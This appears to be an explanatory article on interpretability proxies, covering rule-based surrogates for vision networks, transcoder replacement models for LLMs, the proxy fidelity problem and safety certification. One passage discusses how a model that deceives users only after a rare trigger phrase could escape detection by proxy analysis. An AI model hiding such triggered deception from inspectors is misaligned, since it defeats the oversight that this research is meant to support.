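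The analysis of that picture still suggested why the network had mistaken basketball for volleyball. The contributions showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both classes. A proxy that made the same mistake could have suggested the same cause, but an inspector would have needed interventions to confirm it.

FaCT uses the same concepts for every image, but their weights change from one image to the next, so a reader gets a new list of contributions each time instead of the short rule for all images that a global proxy offers. It also requires a particular kind of network from the start, so it can't explain a standard network that is already trained.

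## Can concept-based proxies be built for large language models?

A large language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, rather than sorting the text into one of a few classes. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write a 200-token reply, a model repeats this calculation 200 times, each time picking a token and adding it to the text.

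The proxies for image classifiers relied on short lists of concepts, such as eyes, noses and mouths for Picasso. Wu and colleagues used four concepts, including the customer's opinion of the food and service, to roughly predict a restaurant review's star rating. But these concepts are little help in predicting the review's next word, which can depend on grammar, a waiter's name three paragraphs earlier, or a fact such as the capital of Denmark. Nobody could list all the relevant concepts in advance, let alone label examples of each. A rule set would also need at least one rule for every token the model might produce.

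Researchers therefore let an algorithm find the concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, can learn millions of features without labels. People then name the features by looking at texts that activate them. But OpenAI (2024) suggested in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that a full map of the concepts in the largest models might take billions or trillions of features.

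A proxy built from so many features cannot be short. Researchers instead build a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which sparse, more readable components replace some of the original ones.

### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things, so they make poor concepts.

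A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but it doesn't describe how the MLP gets from one to the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP itself. Their transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

TC(x) = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and there are far more features than numbers in x. Training minimises

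‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A transcoder has the same structure and penalty on active features as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reproduce the input itself.

This makes it possible to calculate how features in different layers are connected. Feature i adds its activation times a fixed vector dᵢ to the residual stream, and a later feature j measures how much of its own vector eⱼ is there. For a single token, the direct contribution of i to j is

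zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Suppose dᵢ = (2, 0, 1) and eⱼ = (1, 3, 1). Their dot product is 3, so an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The 3 is the same for every text, as a global proxy requires, although the activation varies. Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted one GPT-2 feature without looking at any text that activated it. They calculated its connection to every token in the vocabulary and found that the strongest connections were to pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owsky".

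They also compared 50 transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features interpretable and one uninterpretable, compared with 38 and four for the autoencoder. The difference is small, but it suggests that imitating the computation doesn't make the features harder to interpret.

### Replacing every MLP

A separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce long chains of near-identical features, because a model often strengthens the same signal in several layers in a row. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder to shorten these chains. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer l, with residual stream xₗ, the features and the predicted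 MLP output are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ

The sum runs over all layers k up to and including l. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The matrix Eₗ determines what activates the features in layer l, and Dₖₗ determines what the features in layer k write to layer l. The training loss adds up the errors and the penalties from all layers:

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

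Here yₗ is the true MLP output, dᵢ is everything feature i writes to all layers, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, every strongly active feature adds about the same penalty, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

The replacement model processes a text as follows:

1. It runs the attention part of each layer exactly as in the original.
2. It computes the layer's features from the current residual stream.
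3. It adds up what these features and those from earlier layers write to this layer, and uses the sum in place of the MLP's output.
4. After the last layer, it calculates the probabilities for the next token as usual.

The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in step 2 it receives activations that already contain its own errors. These errors can compound from layer to layer.

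Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest version for the research model matched the original's most likely token on only 50 percent of test prompts, though this is far above chance given the size of the vocabulary.

Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80 percent. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the 50 percent score. Because the original was right on every prompt used, agreement with it is the same as accuracy, so the score can't show whether the replacement model reproduces any of the original's mistakes.

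### An exact copy for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turn the replacement model into a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. If an MLP output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the constant is 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from that run. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt.

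The match would be exact even if the transcoder's features were always zero, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output, so it is no evidence that the features are good. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured the share of influence on the output that could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, rather than to error terms. For one example prompt, this share was 61 percent with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 percent with separate transcoders for each layer.

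The constants are also wrong for any other prompt. On another prompt, the MLP output might be 3.0 and the transcoder's prediction 3.5, so the constant would have to be −0.5. An engineer has to build a new local replacement model for each prompt, so, like LIME, the method explains one input at a time. Around a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections between features. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

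Fixing the attention patterns can remove the step that someone wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for the text after "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct, because the model had used attention to pick out the right option. The model also refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, but they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal because nearly everything the graph showed at the scrambled words was error terms. Transcoders are likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs like this one, which are often the ones a safety inspector cares about most.

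Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to activations in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about the original model, but each one needs its own test.

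The connections between features that hold for all prompts would form a global proxy. These connections were readable for sums of small numbers. For example, a feature for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the connections hard to understand, partly because many of them are interference between unrelated features. The global proxy their method produces is therefore hard to read, though people can read its local proxies with some effort.

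### Loss recovered

Researchers often measure fidelity by how much worse a language model predicts text after the replacement. The usual metric is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent, and a loss of 2.5 to 8.2 percent.

Many papers convert the loss into a share recovered:

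loss recovered = (L₀ − L_proxy) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, L_proxy is the loss with the proxy component in place, and L₀ is the loss when the activations the component should supply are set to zero. A score of 100 percent means the replacement left the loss unchanged, and 0 percent means it was no better than zeroing the activations.

Deleting activations can ruin a model completely, which makes L₀ very large and inflates the score. In this example, the original model's loss is 2.00, and its loss after deletion is 12.00. Suppose also that every tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 0.25 for models of this kind.

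| Version | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| With proxy A | 2.25 | 97.5% | 10% |
| With proxy B | 2.50 | 95% | 1% |
| Activations set to zero | 12.00 | 0% | not applicable |

Proxy B recovers 95 percent of the loss, but with it in place, the model predicts text only as well as one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The missing 5 percent could include most of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. OpenAI reported a real case similar to proxy A, in which passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder made the model perform like one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

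The score also depends on the baseline. If researchers replaced the activations with their averages instead of zeros and the resulting loss were 6.00, proxy B would recover only 87.5 percent. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the difference in loss directly.

Both versions compare predictions with the actual text instead of the original model's predictions, so neither measures fidelity in the sense used for image classifiers. A completely different language model with a loss of 2.50 would also recover 95 percent.

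### The proxy fidelity problem

The "proxy fidelity problem," as Barez and colleagues call it, is the difficulty of showing that a proxy has learned the original model's mechanisms and not just its outputs. A proxy may contain features and circuits (connected parts that carry out one task) that the original lacks, and may lack some that the original has.

Both can happen even when the proxy reproduces every layer's output perfectly. Suppose a language model produces warnings about giving medicine to children. Its first MLP outputs u, which represents a dosing question, when a text contains a medicine's name and a request for a dose. Its second MLP outputs v, which represents a warning, when u is present and the text mentions a child. A cross-layer transcoder can match both outputs with two features in the first layer. Feature P activates when the text contains a medicine, a dose request and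 a child, and it writes to both u and v. Feature Q activates when the text contains a medicine and a dose request but no child, and it writes only to u.

| Text | u and v in the original | Active feature in the proxy | u and v in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, dose and child | 1 and 1 | P | 1 and 1 |
| Medicine and dose, no child | 1 and 0 | Q | 1 and 0 |
| Anything else | 0 and 0 | none | 0 and 0 |

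Q exists only in the proxy, and the proxy has no step from u to v. If an engineer erases u after the first layer, the original model stops warning, but the proxy still warns because P writes to v directly. The sparsity penalty favours this proxy because, for a text with all three facts, it needs only one active feature, P, while a faithful copy needs two, one for u and one for v.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small logical model whose true circuits are known. Cross-layer transcoders rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

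Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. On a prompt about capitals, the layer-by-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version confined the Copenhagen features to the first layer, which made the graph simpler but hid this interaction.

The problem is most serious when people draw conclusions from what a proxy lacks. Suppose researchers search a proxy for a mechanism that makes the model deceive its users and find none. Barez and colleagues argue that the researchers can conclude only that they didn't find one in the proxy. The original model may compute the same outputs in another way, as in the medicine example, or the mechanism may be in the part of the original that the proxy fails to reproduce. And if a model deceives people only after a rare trigger phrase that never occurs in the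 proxy's training texts, the training loss doesn't reward a feature that detects the phrase.

Researchers can test a mechanism they find by switching off the corresponding activations in the original model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can't run this test when they find no mechanism, because they don't have any activations to switch off.

Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the model the researchers examined and which tools they used. Others can assess a claim such as "We found no deception circuit among the top 10 percent of connections", but not the unqualified claim that the model has no deception circuit. Barez and colleagues also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside any such analysis.

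One proposed way to reduce the problem is to treat the proxy as a causal abstraction of the original and use swap tests to check or train it. In the medicine example, swapping u would expose the missing step. But a swap can reveal a hidden trigger only if one of the inputs contains it.

The other proposal is to prove a mathematical limit on how much the proxy's computation can differ from the original model's when the proxy reconstructs activations to a given accuracy. Nobody has yet derived a useful limit. The medicine example suggests that one would need further assumptions, because the proxy in that example has no reconstruction error and still computes v differently.

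### Features that change with the training run

Learned features vary with the number of features learned as well as with the random starting point of training. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

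To find out what makes the model write "during", someone would have to group several features by hand, and another transcoder would need a different grouping. Larger transcoders reproduce the model better, but their concepts can be less useful.

### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid learned features altogether. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

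They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm froze as many neurons and channels as possible at their average values while keeping the loss below a target. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The complete circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

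One circuit also led to a correct prediction about other models. It measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error.

Such a sparse model is not yet a proxy for a dense model, because it learned the task independently. To link the two, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the models before each attention layer and MLP. They also ran hybrids that used the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids' outputs matched the dense model's.

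Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing a channel in the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and translating the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon also had the expected effect, but a weaker one. These experiments test the dense model's mechanisms, which has not been done for most proxies. But they cover only two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

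Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding on short English texts, though the advantage of sparse models was smaller on one of three tasks. Drori then checked whether the pruned circuits reflected what the full models were doing. One test showed that pruning can assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned. The pruning algorithm had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

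Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders were the same, which suggests that they used the second name and, like the proxy that recognised cars by their wheels, gave the right answers for a different reason from the model's.

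Drori says these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted activations to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on splitting up models' weights suggests an explanation, which is that with enough nodes to delete, an algorithm can find deletions whose side effects cancel out to give the right answer. The suggested remedy is to delete random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit has to work whichever of them are missing.

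Making an existing model sparse can change its mechanisms as well. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that circuits in GPT-2 overlapped by only about 40 to 50 percent with those in its sparse version. The paper presents this change as a goal, because it aims to reorganise the model to make it more readable. But for someone inspecting the original GPT-2, the sparse version is a different model with similar behaviour.

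### Continue with proxies or study the model directly?

Researchers who continue this work can point to results that no short rule set could have produced. They have used replacement models to propose mechanisms in a commercial language model, and these held up when tested in the original model. Interest also extends beyond Anthropic. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published joint replications and extensions of the circuit-tracing work on Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability research.

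Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than equally capable dense ones, but Gao and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could build readable sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuit patterns in larger models. Or they could link a sparse model to a leading model only for a narrow, important type of input, such as requests the model should refuse. The second plan would keep the compute manageable, but the proxy would no longer be global.

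Cost is also an argument for stopping. Barez and colleagues report that building a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and the leading models are far larger. They warn that spending money this way may delay simpler protections, such as safeguards based on a model's behaviour.

Some researchers have gone back to analyzing the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on the neurons. If this finding holds up, it removes one of the main reasons for learning features. It also lets researchers avoid the question of whether a replacement computes in the same way as the original model. It may still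 be hard to say what each neuron represents.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) approximates each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, and treats the values passed between A and B as the units of a circuit. This method doesn't require training a separate network, and it worked on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. However, replacing all the matrices at once required further training of the remaining weights.

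The weights of ordinary, dense models may be too hard to interpret one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) searched automatically for readable descriptions of single weights. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, it found descriptions for up to 20 to 30 percent in sparse models but only 0 to 3 percent in dense ones. Studying a dense model directly removes the doubt about whether a proxy matches it, but most of the weights researchers would then have to interpret have no simple description yet.

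## What can an inspector find by examining a proxy?

Schwalbe's thesis names three main types of error in vision networks: failure to generalise to new images, lack of robustness, and faulty internal logic. An inspector can look for faulty logic by checking two requirements. The first is that any rules people find in the network should make sense, which the inspector checks by reading a proxy. The second is that the network's outputs should follow any rules people state in advance, which the inspector checks by measuring how often the network breaks them.

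For example, the proxy for a pedestrian detector might contain the rule "person if there is a leg on a pavement". An inspector would object that people also walk on roads. The inspector could also start from the requirement that eyes usually belong to an obstacle, and look for images where a concept detector finds an eye but the network reports no obstacle.

### Defects that show up in the rules

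Suppose the proxies for four pedestrian detectors contained these rules:

| Rule for "person" | Defect | Where the network may fail |
|---|---|---|
| There is a leg | Missing concept: heads play no part | It misses someone standing behind a parked car |
| There is a head above a leg, in an upright position | Wrong relation: posture shouldn't matter | It misses someone lying on the road |
| There is a head above some legs | Ignored count: two legs and four legs have the same effect | It reports a dog as a person |
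| There is a leg on a pavement | Reliance on background | It misses someone crossing the road |

The inspector can use each rule to choose images to test on the network itself. These tests are necessary because the proxy may reach its answers differently from the network.

A condition missing from a rule is weaker evidence than a suspicious condition that is present. Rule learners are designed to produce short rules, so they drop any condition that isn't needed to separate the examples. VGG16's rule for Picasso faces left out the second eye for this reason, but the network may still use it.

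Finzel and colleagues used CoReX, their method for learning rules over a network's filters, to find irregularities. They grouped photographs of faces by the rules that covered them. The images in one small group shared a concept that turned out to be an artefact at the image border. Another photograph, of a man whom the network had misclassified as a woman, fitted none of the rules for "female". CoReX also classified one teapot differently from the network, because the spout was not among the concepts most relevant to the network's classification of that image. Images that a proxy fails to cover are therefore worth inspecting, even when the network classifies them correctly.

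Finzel and colleagues then told the rule learner not to use the border artefact. The new rules covered all the previous examples except the one with the artefact. This improved the proxy but left the network unchanged, so the network may still rely on the border.

*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check whether a network uses a concept in a particular image. The method traces relevance backwards from a detection, as CoReX does, but at one layer it keeps only the part that lies along a concept vector. It then continues back to the pixels and produces a heatmap for that concept, such as "wheel". The results differed greatly between concept vectors, so an unconvincing heatmap may be due to a poor vector rather than an unused concept.

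### Defects that a proxy misses

A proxy can't reveal a problem with something outside its concept list. If a network fails to detect people carrying umbrellas and the engineer has no concept detector for umbrellas, no rule in the proxy can include umbrellas.

Adding the concept might not help if umbrellas are rare. If they appear in one image in 200, a proxy that ignores them loses at most half a percentage point of fidelity, so a learner may leave them out to keep the proxy small. As with the unlit cars in the dark, the inspector would have to measure fidelity separately on images with umbrellas, and would need to suspect the problem already to do so.

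### Checking a rule without a proxy

An inspector who already has a rule in mind does not need to fit a proxy. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They trained concept detectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles on each network's activations, then compared the masks these produced with the boxes the network drew around people.

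They used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). This lets the check use the detectors' confidence directly. One version works as follows:

1. Combine the values for the body parts at each pixel. Two values u and v give u + v − uv, so 0.5 for "eye" and 0.6 for "arm" give 0.8 for "body part".
2. Give every pixel inside a predicted person box the network's confidence in that box, and every other pixel 0.
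3. Calculate an alarm value for each pixel. If a is the value for "body part" and b is the value for "person", then alarm = a × (1 − b).
4. Average the alarm over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the size of a head, and use the highest average as the score for the image.

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the alarm is 0.72, because there seems to be a body part without a person. If b is 0.9, the alarm is only 0.08. The averaging in step 4 keeps single stray pixels from triggering an alarm.

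Schwalbe and colleagues tested the alarms against hand-labelled people. They counted an image as faulty if the network had missed people in at least half the pixels of any such window. On EfficientDet, one alarm threshold caught at least 98 percent of the faulty images, and at least 60 percent of its alarms were correct. A stricter threshold made at least 95 percent of the alarms correct but was guaranteed to catch only 10 percent of the faulty images.

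The 98 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because EfficientDet's faults seem to have been very common. The paper reports that 27.7 percent of images were faulty but doesn't specify the network. It also reports F10, a version of F1 that weights recall much more than precision. If 27.7 percent of images were faulty, an alarm that went off for every image would have an F10 of 0.975, the same as Mask R-CNN's best value. EfficientDet's best value was 0.993, which by the same calculation suggests that about 58 percent of its images were faulty.

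| Network | Estimated share of faulty images | F1 if every image triggers an alarm | Best F1 of the fuzzy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 27.7% | 0.434 | 0.466 |
| EfficientDet D1 | about 58% | about 0.74 | 0.755 |

If these estimates are right, flagging every image would catch all of EfficientDet's faulty images, and 58 percent of the flags would be correct. Using the check to catch 98 percent of them would save very little work. The stricter threshold is more useful because it gives an engineer a short list of images that nearly all contain real errors.

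Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the alarm threshold was untuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, the F1 score on EfficientDet was 0.42 with true-or-false logic and up to 0.59 with fuzzy logic. With the best threshold for each version, the difference was less than 0.01.

Schwalbe and colleagues also looked through the images that broke the rule most severely. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person split the visible body into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. An engineer can act on such findings, for example by adding training images of partly hidden people.

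The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, can reveal boxes drawn where there is nobody. Such boxes were rare, at 1.6 percent for Mask R-CNN and 0.03 percent for EfficientDet. Even with tuned thresholds, the rule's F1 scores were at most about 0.25 and 0.12, respectively.

A fuzzy check uses the network's actual outputs, so there is no need to establish that a proxy matches them. But the check relies on the concept detectors, which were imprecise, with overlap scores (IoU) between about 0.14 and 0.44 at their best thresholds. If the activations contain no sign of a leg, the leg detector finds nothing and the check doesn't flag the missed pedestrian. A network's outputs can also satisfy the rule even if the network doesn't use eyes or limbs to recognise people.

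### Class prototypes

Both methods described so far need someone to choose concepts or rules. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) summarises how a network usually recognises a class, without needing a list of named concepts. It treats each neuron in a layer as a concept and calculates the neuron's relevance to the network's answer for every training image of the class. Each image is then represented by a list of these relevance values, ν.

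Images that the network recognises in similar ways have similar lists, so they form clusters. Dreyer and colleagues describe the clusters with a Gaussian mixture model:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μᵢ and spread Cᵢ, and λᵢ is its share of the total. The centres are the class prototypes. A class may have several, such as one for flamingos standing in water and another for close-ups. For a new image, a low p(ν) means that the network has used an unusual combination of concepts. Subtracting the nearest prototype shows what is unusual, as in this example with invented values:

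| | Feather | Red | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo prototype | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New image | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Here the network relied less on redness and more on water than usual. The picture might just show a pale flamingo, which would be harmless, or the network might call any bird on a lake a flamingo.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet and found several shortcuts. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a Chinese watermark across the photographs, which an engineer would be unlikely to include in a list of carton concepts. Another group of carton images showed cats sitting in boxes, and cat features increased the network's confidence in "carton". The prototypes also revealed mislabeled images, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat".

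An inspector needs to look at both the main prototype and the unusual images. A search for unusual images would have missed the watermark, because it was part of the typical carton. Someone looking only at the main prototype would have missed the cats, which formed a cluster far from it.

The same scores can help detect inputs that don't belong to any of the network's classes. On networks trained to recognise birds, Dreyer and colleagues measured how often an unrelated image got a more unusual score than a bird image. The average was 98.0 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the best of three other methods. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one of those other methods was slightly better on average.

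In one failure, the method treated a blurred, unrelated photograph as a normal "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to associate blur with ties. Many of the training images for that class had low resolution.

Prototypes describe typical uses of concepts but don't give a rule that reproduces the network's answers, so they are not a proxy. People also have to work out what each neuron represents and choose how many prototypes to fit. The estimates of spread become unstable when there are few training images.

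### Asking a proxy questions

A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read. An inspector could still use it to answer specific questions, such as "If the head is hidden, what else must be visible for the answer to be 'person'?" *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of query. It works on decision trees for tabular data, where every input is a row of named values.

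ReasonX translates each path from the root of the tree to a leaf into a set of linear inequalities. The user adds further conditions, and a solver finds the inputs that satisfy all of them. One of State and colleagues' examples is a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if

0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100

where T₁ is the room temperature in degrees Celsius and T₂ is the extra warmth from a heater. A user who knows only that T₁ is −10 can ask when the water would be liquid. The answer is whenever T₂ is between 10 and 110. Most explanation tools would need a value for T₂ before they could say anything.

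Users can also ask for the smallest change that would lead to a different answer, and can exclude impossible changes, such as a lower age. Another query compares two models. State and colleagues simulated retraining by fitting two trees to different halves of a data set on people's incomes. For one person, the query showed that a capital gain above $5,095.50 was enough to change the first tree's prediction to "over $50,000", while the second tree required more than $5,119. An inspector could easily overlook this gap when reading the two trees separately.

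In that example, the trees were the models under study. When a tree is only a proxy, answers drawn from it may be wrong for the original model. State and colleagues tested proxies of depth three on five data sets, mostly about credit and income, and fidelity ranged from 77 to 98 percent. The original model in their worked example was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the example provides little evidence about deep networks.

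For many queries, ReasonX can test its answer by drawing 10,000 random inputs that fit it, running the original model on them and reporting how often the answer holds. An inspector then knows the fidelity of that specific answer, not just of the whole proxy. However, the random inputs ignore correlations between features, so some may describe people who couldn't exist.

ReasonX could in principle take a table of concept values as input, but the safeguard would be difficult to apply to an image classifier. The tool could generate a row such as "head: no, leg: yes, arm: yes", but the network only accepts images, so someone would have to find or generate photographs that match each row.

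State and colleagues also used queries to look for dependence on age, race and sex. A high-fidelity proxy can still mislead an auditor about bias, so the auditor needs to confirm any such finding on the original model.

### Do the explanations help people?

Finzel and colleagues asked four people with birdwatching experience to judge CoReX's explanations. Three had experience identifying or counting birds, and the fourth was a professional bird photographer. The photographs showed four species of sparrow and four of blackbird. Within each family, a network had learned to separate one pair of species from the other, such as Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows.

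For each example, the raters ranked four explanations by how useful they were for telling the birds apart: a heatmap, a rule in ordinary language, CoReX's combination of the two, and an official description of the species. They generally preferred the combination and the official description to the heatmap or the rule alone.

Finzel and colleagues measured how consistently the raters ranked the explanations with Krippendorff's alpha:

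α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Birds | Items rated | α |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 32 | 0.70 |
| Blackbirds | 32 | 0.18 |
| All | 64 | 0.44 |

On the paper's scale, an agreement score below 0.67 is low, so only the sparrow ratings reached moderate agreement. The raters disagreed about blackbirds 82 percent as much as they would have by chance. Finzel and colleagues treat the results as a sound basis for comparing the explanations, but that is hard to accept for the blackbirds.

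The preference for the combined explanation is also unsurprising, since it contains everything in the other two CoReX explanations. Like the volunteers in the FaCT study, the raters only gave their opinions of the explanations and didn't have to predict the network's answers, find its mistakes or correct it.

Even in a prediction task, an expert could ignore the explanation and predict most of the bird classifiers' answers by identifying the bird, because the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 on test photographs. A better test would use many photographs that the classifiers get wrong and compare people who have seen the proxy's rules with people who haven't.

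## Can a proxy serve as evidence for certification?

Before a carmaker sells a system that could hurt someone, it must show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documents, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. An assessor wants to know which claim each piece of evidence supports, and why.

Schwalbe lists three common principles for judging whether a system is safe enough. The first is that its risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The second is that its overall risk must be no higher than that of a comparable existing system, which for an automated car would be a car with a human driver. The third is that it may raise a person's yearly risk of death by no more than a fixed percentage. The first principle is hard to apply to neural networks because it presupposes an established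 best practice.

Engineers build the argument from the top down, starting with hazards such as a car that brakes for no reason or fails to brake for a pedestrian. They trace each hazard to requirements on individual components, then attach evidence to each requirement. A proxy could be part of the evidence for a pedestrian detector.

### Where a proxy fits in the argument

The three main claims in Schwalbe's template for a perception network are that the network generalises to new images, withstands disturbances and applies correct logic. Each claim corresponds to one of the three types of error. Inspecting a proxy supports the claim about logic, as do checks against rules that engineers wrote in advance.

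*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) puts global rule extraction in the same position in an earlier template. The rest of that template covers the development process, test data, robustness, and mechanisms that catch remaining faults, so even a perfect proxy would support only a small part of the safety case.

A safety case also has to justify the step from each piece of evidence to the claim above it. With a proxy, the evidence is that the proxy's rules are sensible, and the claim is that the network's are too. This step assumes that the two work in the same way. High fidelity doesn't establish this, so an assessor should ask for separate evidence, such as the results of changing one concept at a time.

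### What the standards and the law require

The current (2018) edition of ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, requires a safety case. According to Schwalbe, the standard's methods for checking software include manual inspection, testing and formal verification (mathematical proof). Neural networks undermine these methods. Testing assumes that software that works on two similar inputs also works on the inputs between them, and inspection assumes that people can read the software. A proxy gives people something to read, but it is a stand-in for the software. Schwalbe's case for proxies rests on an analogy between reading a proxy and inspecting code, not on a clause in the standard that accepts a stand-in.

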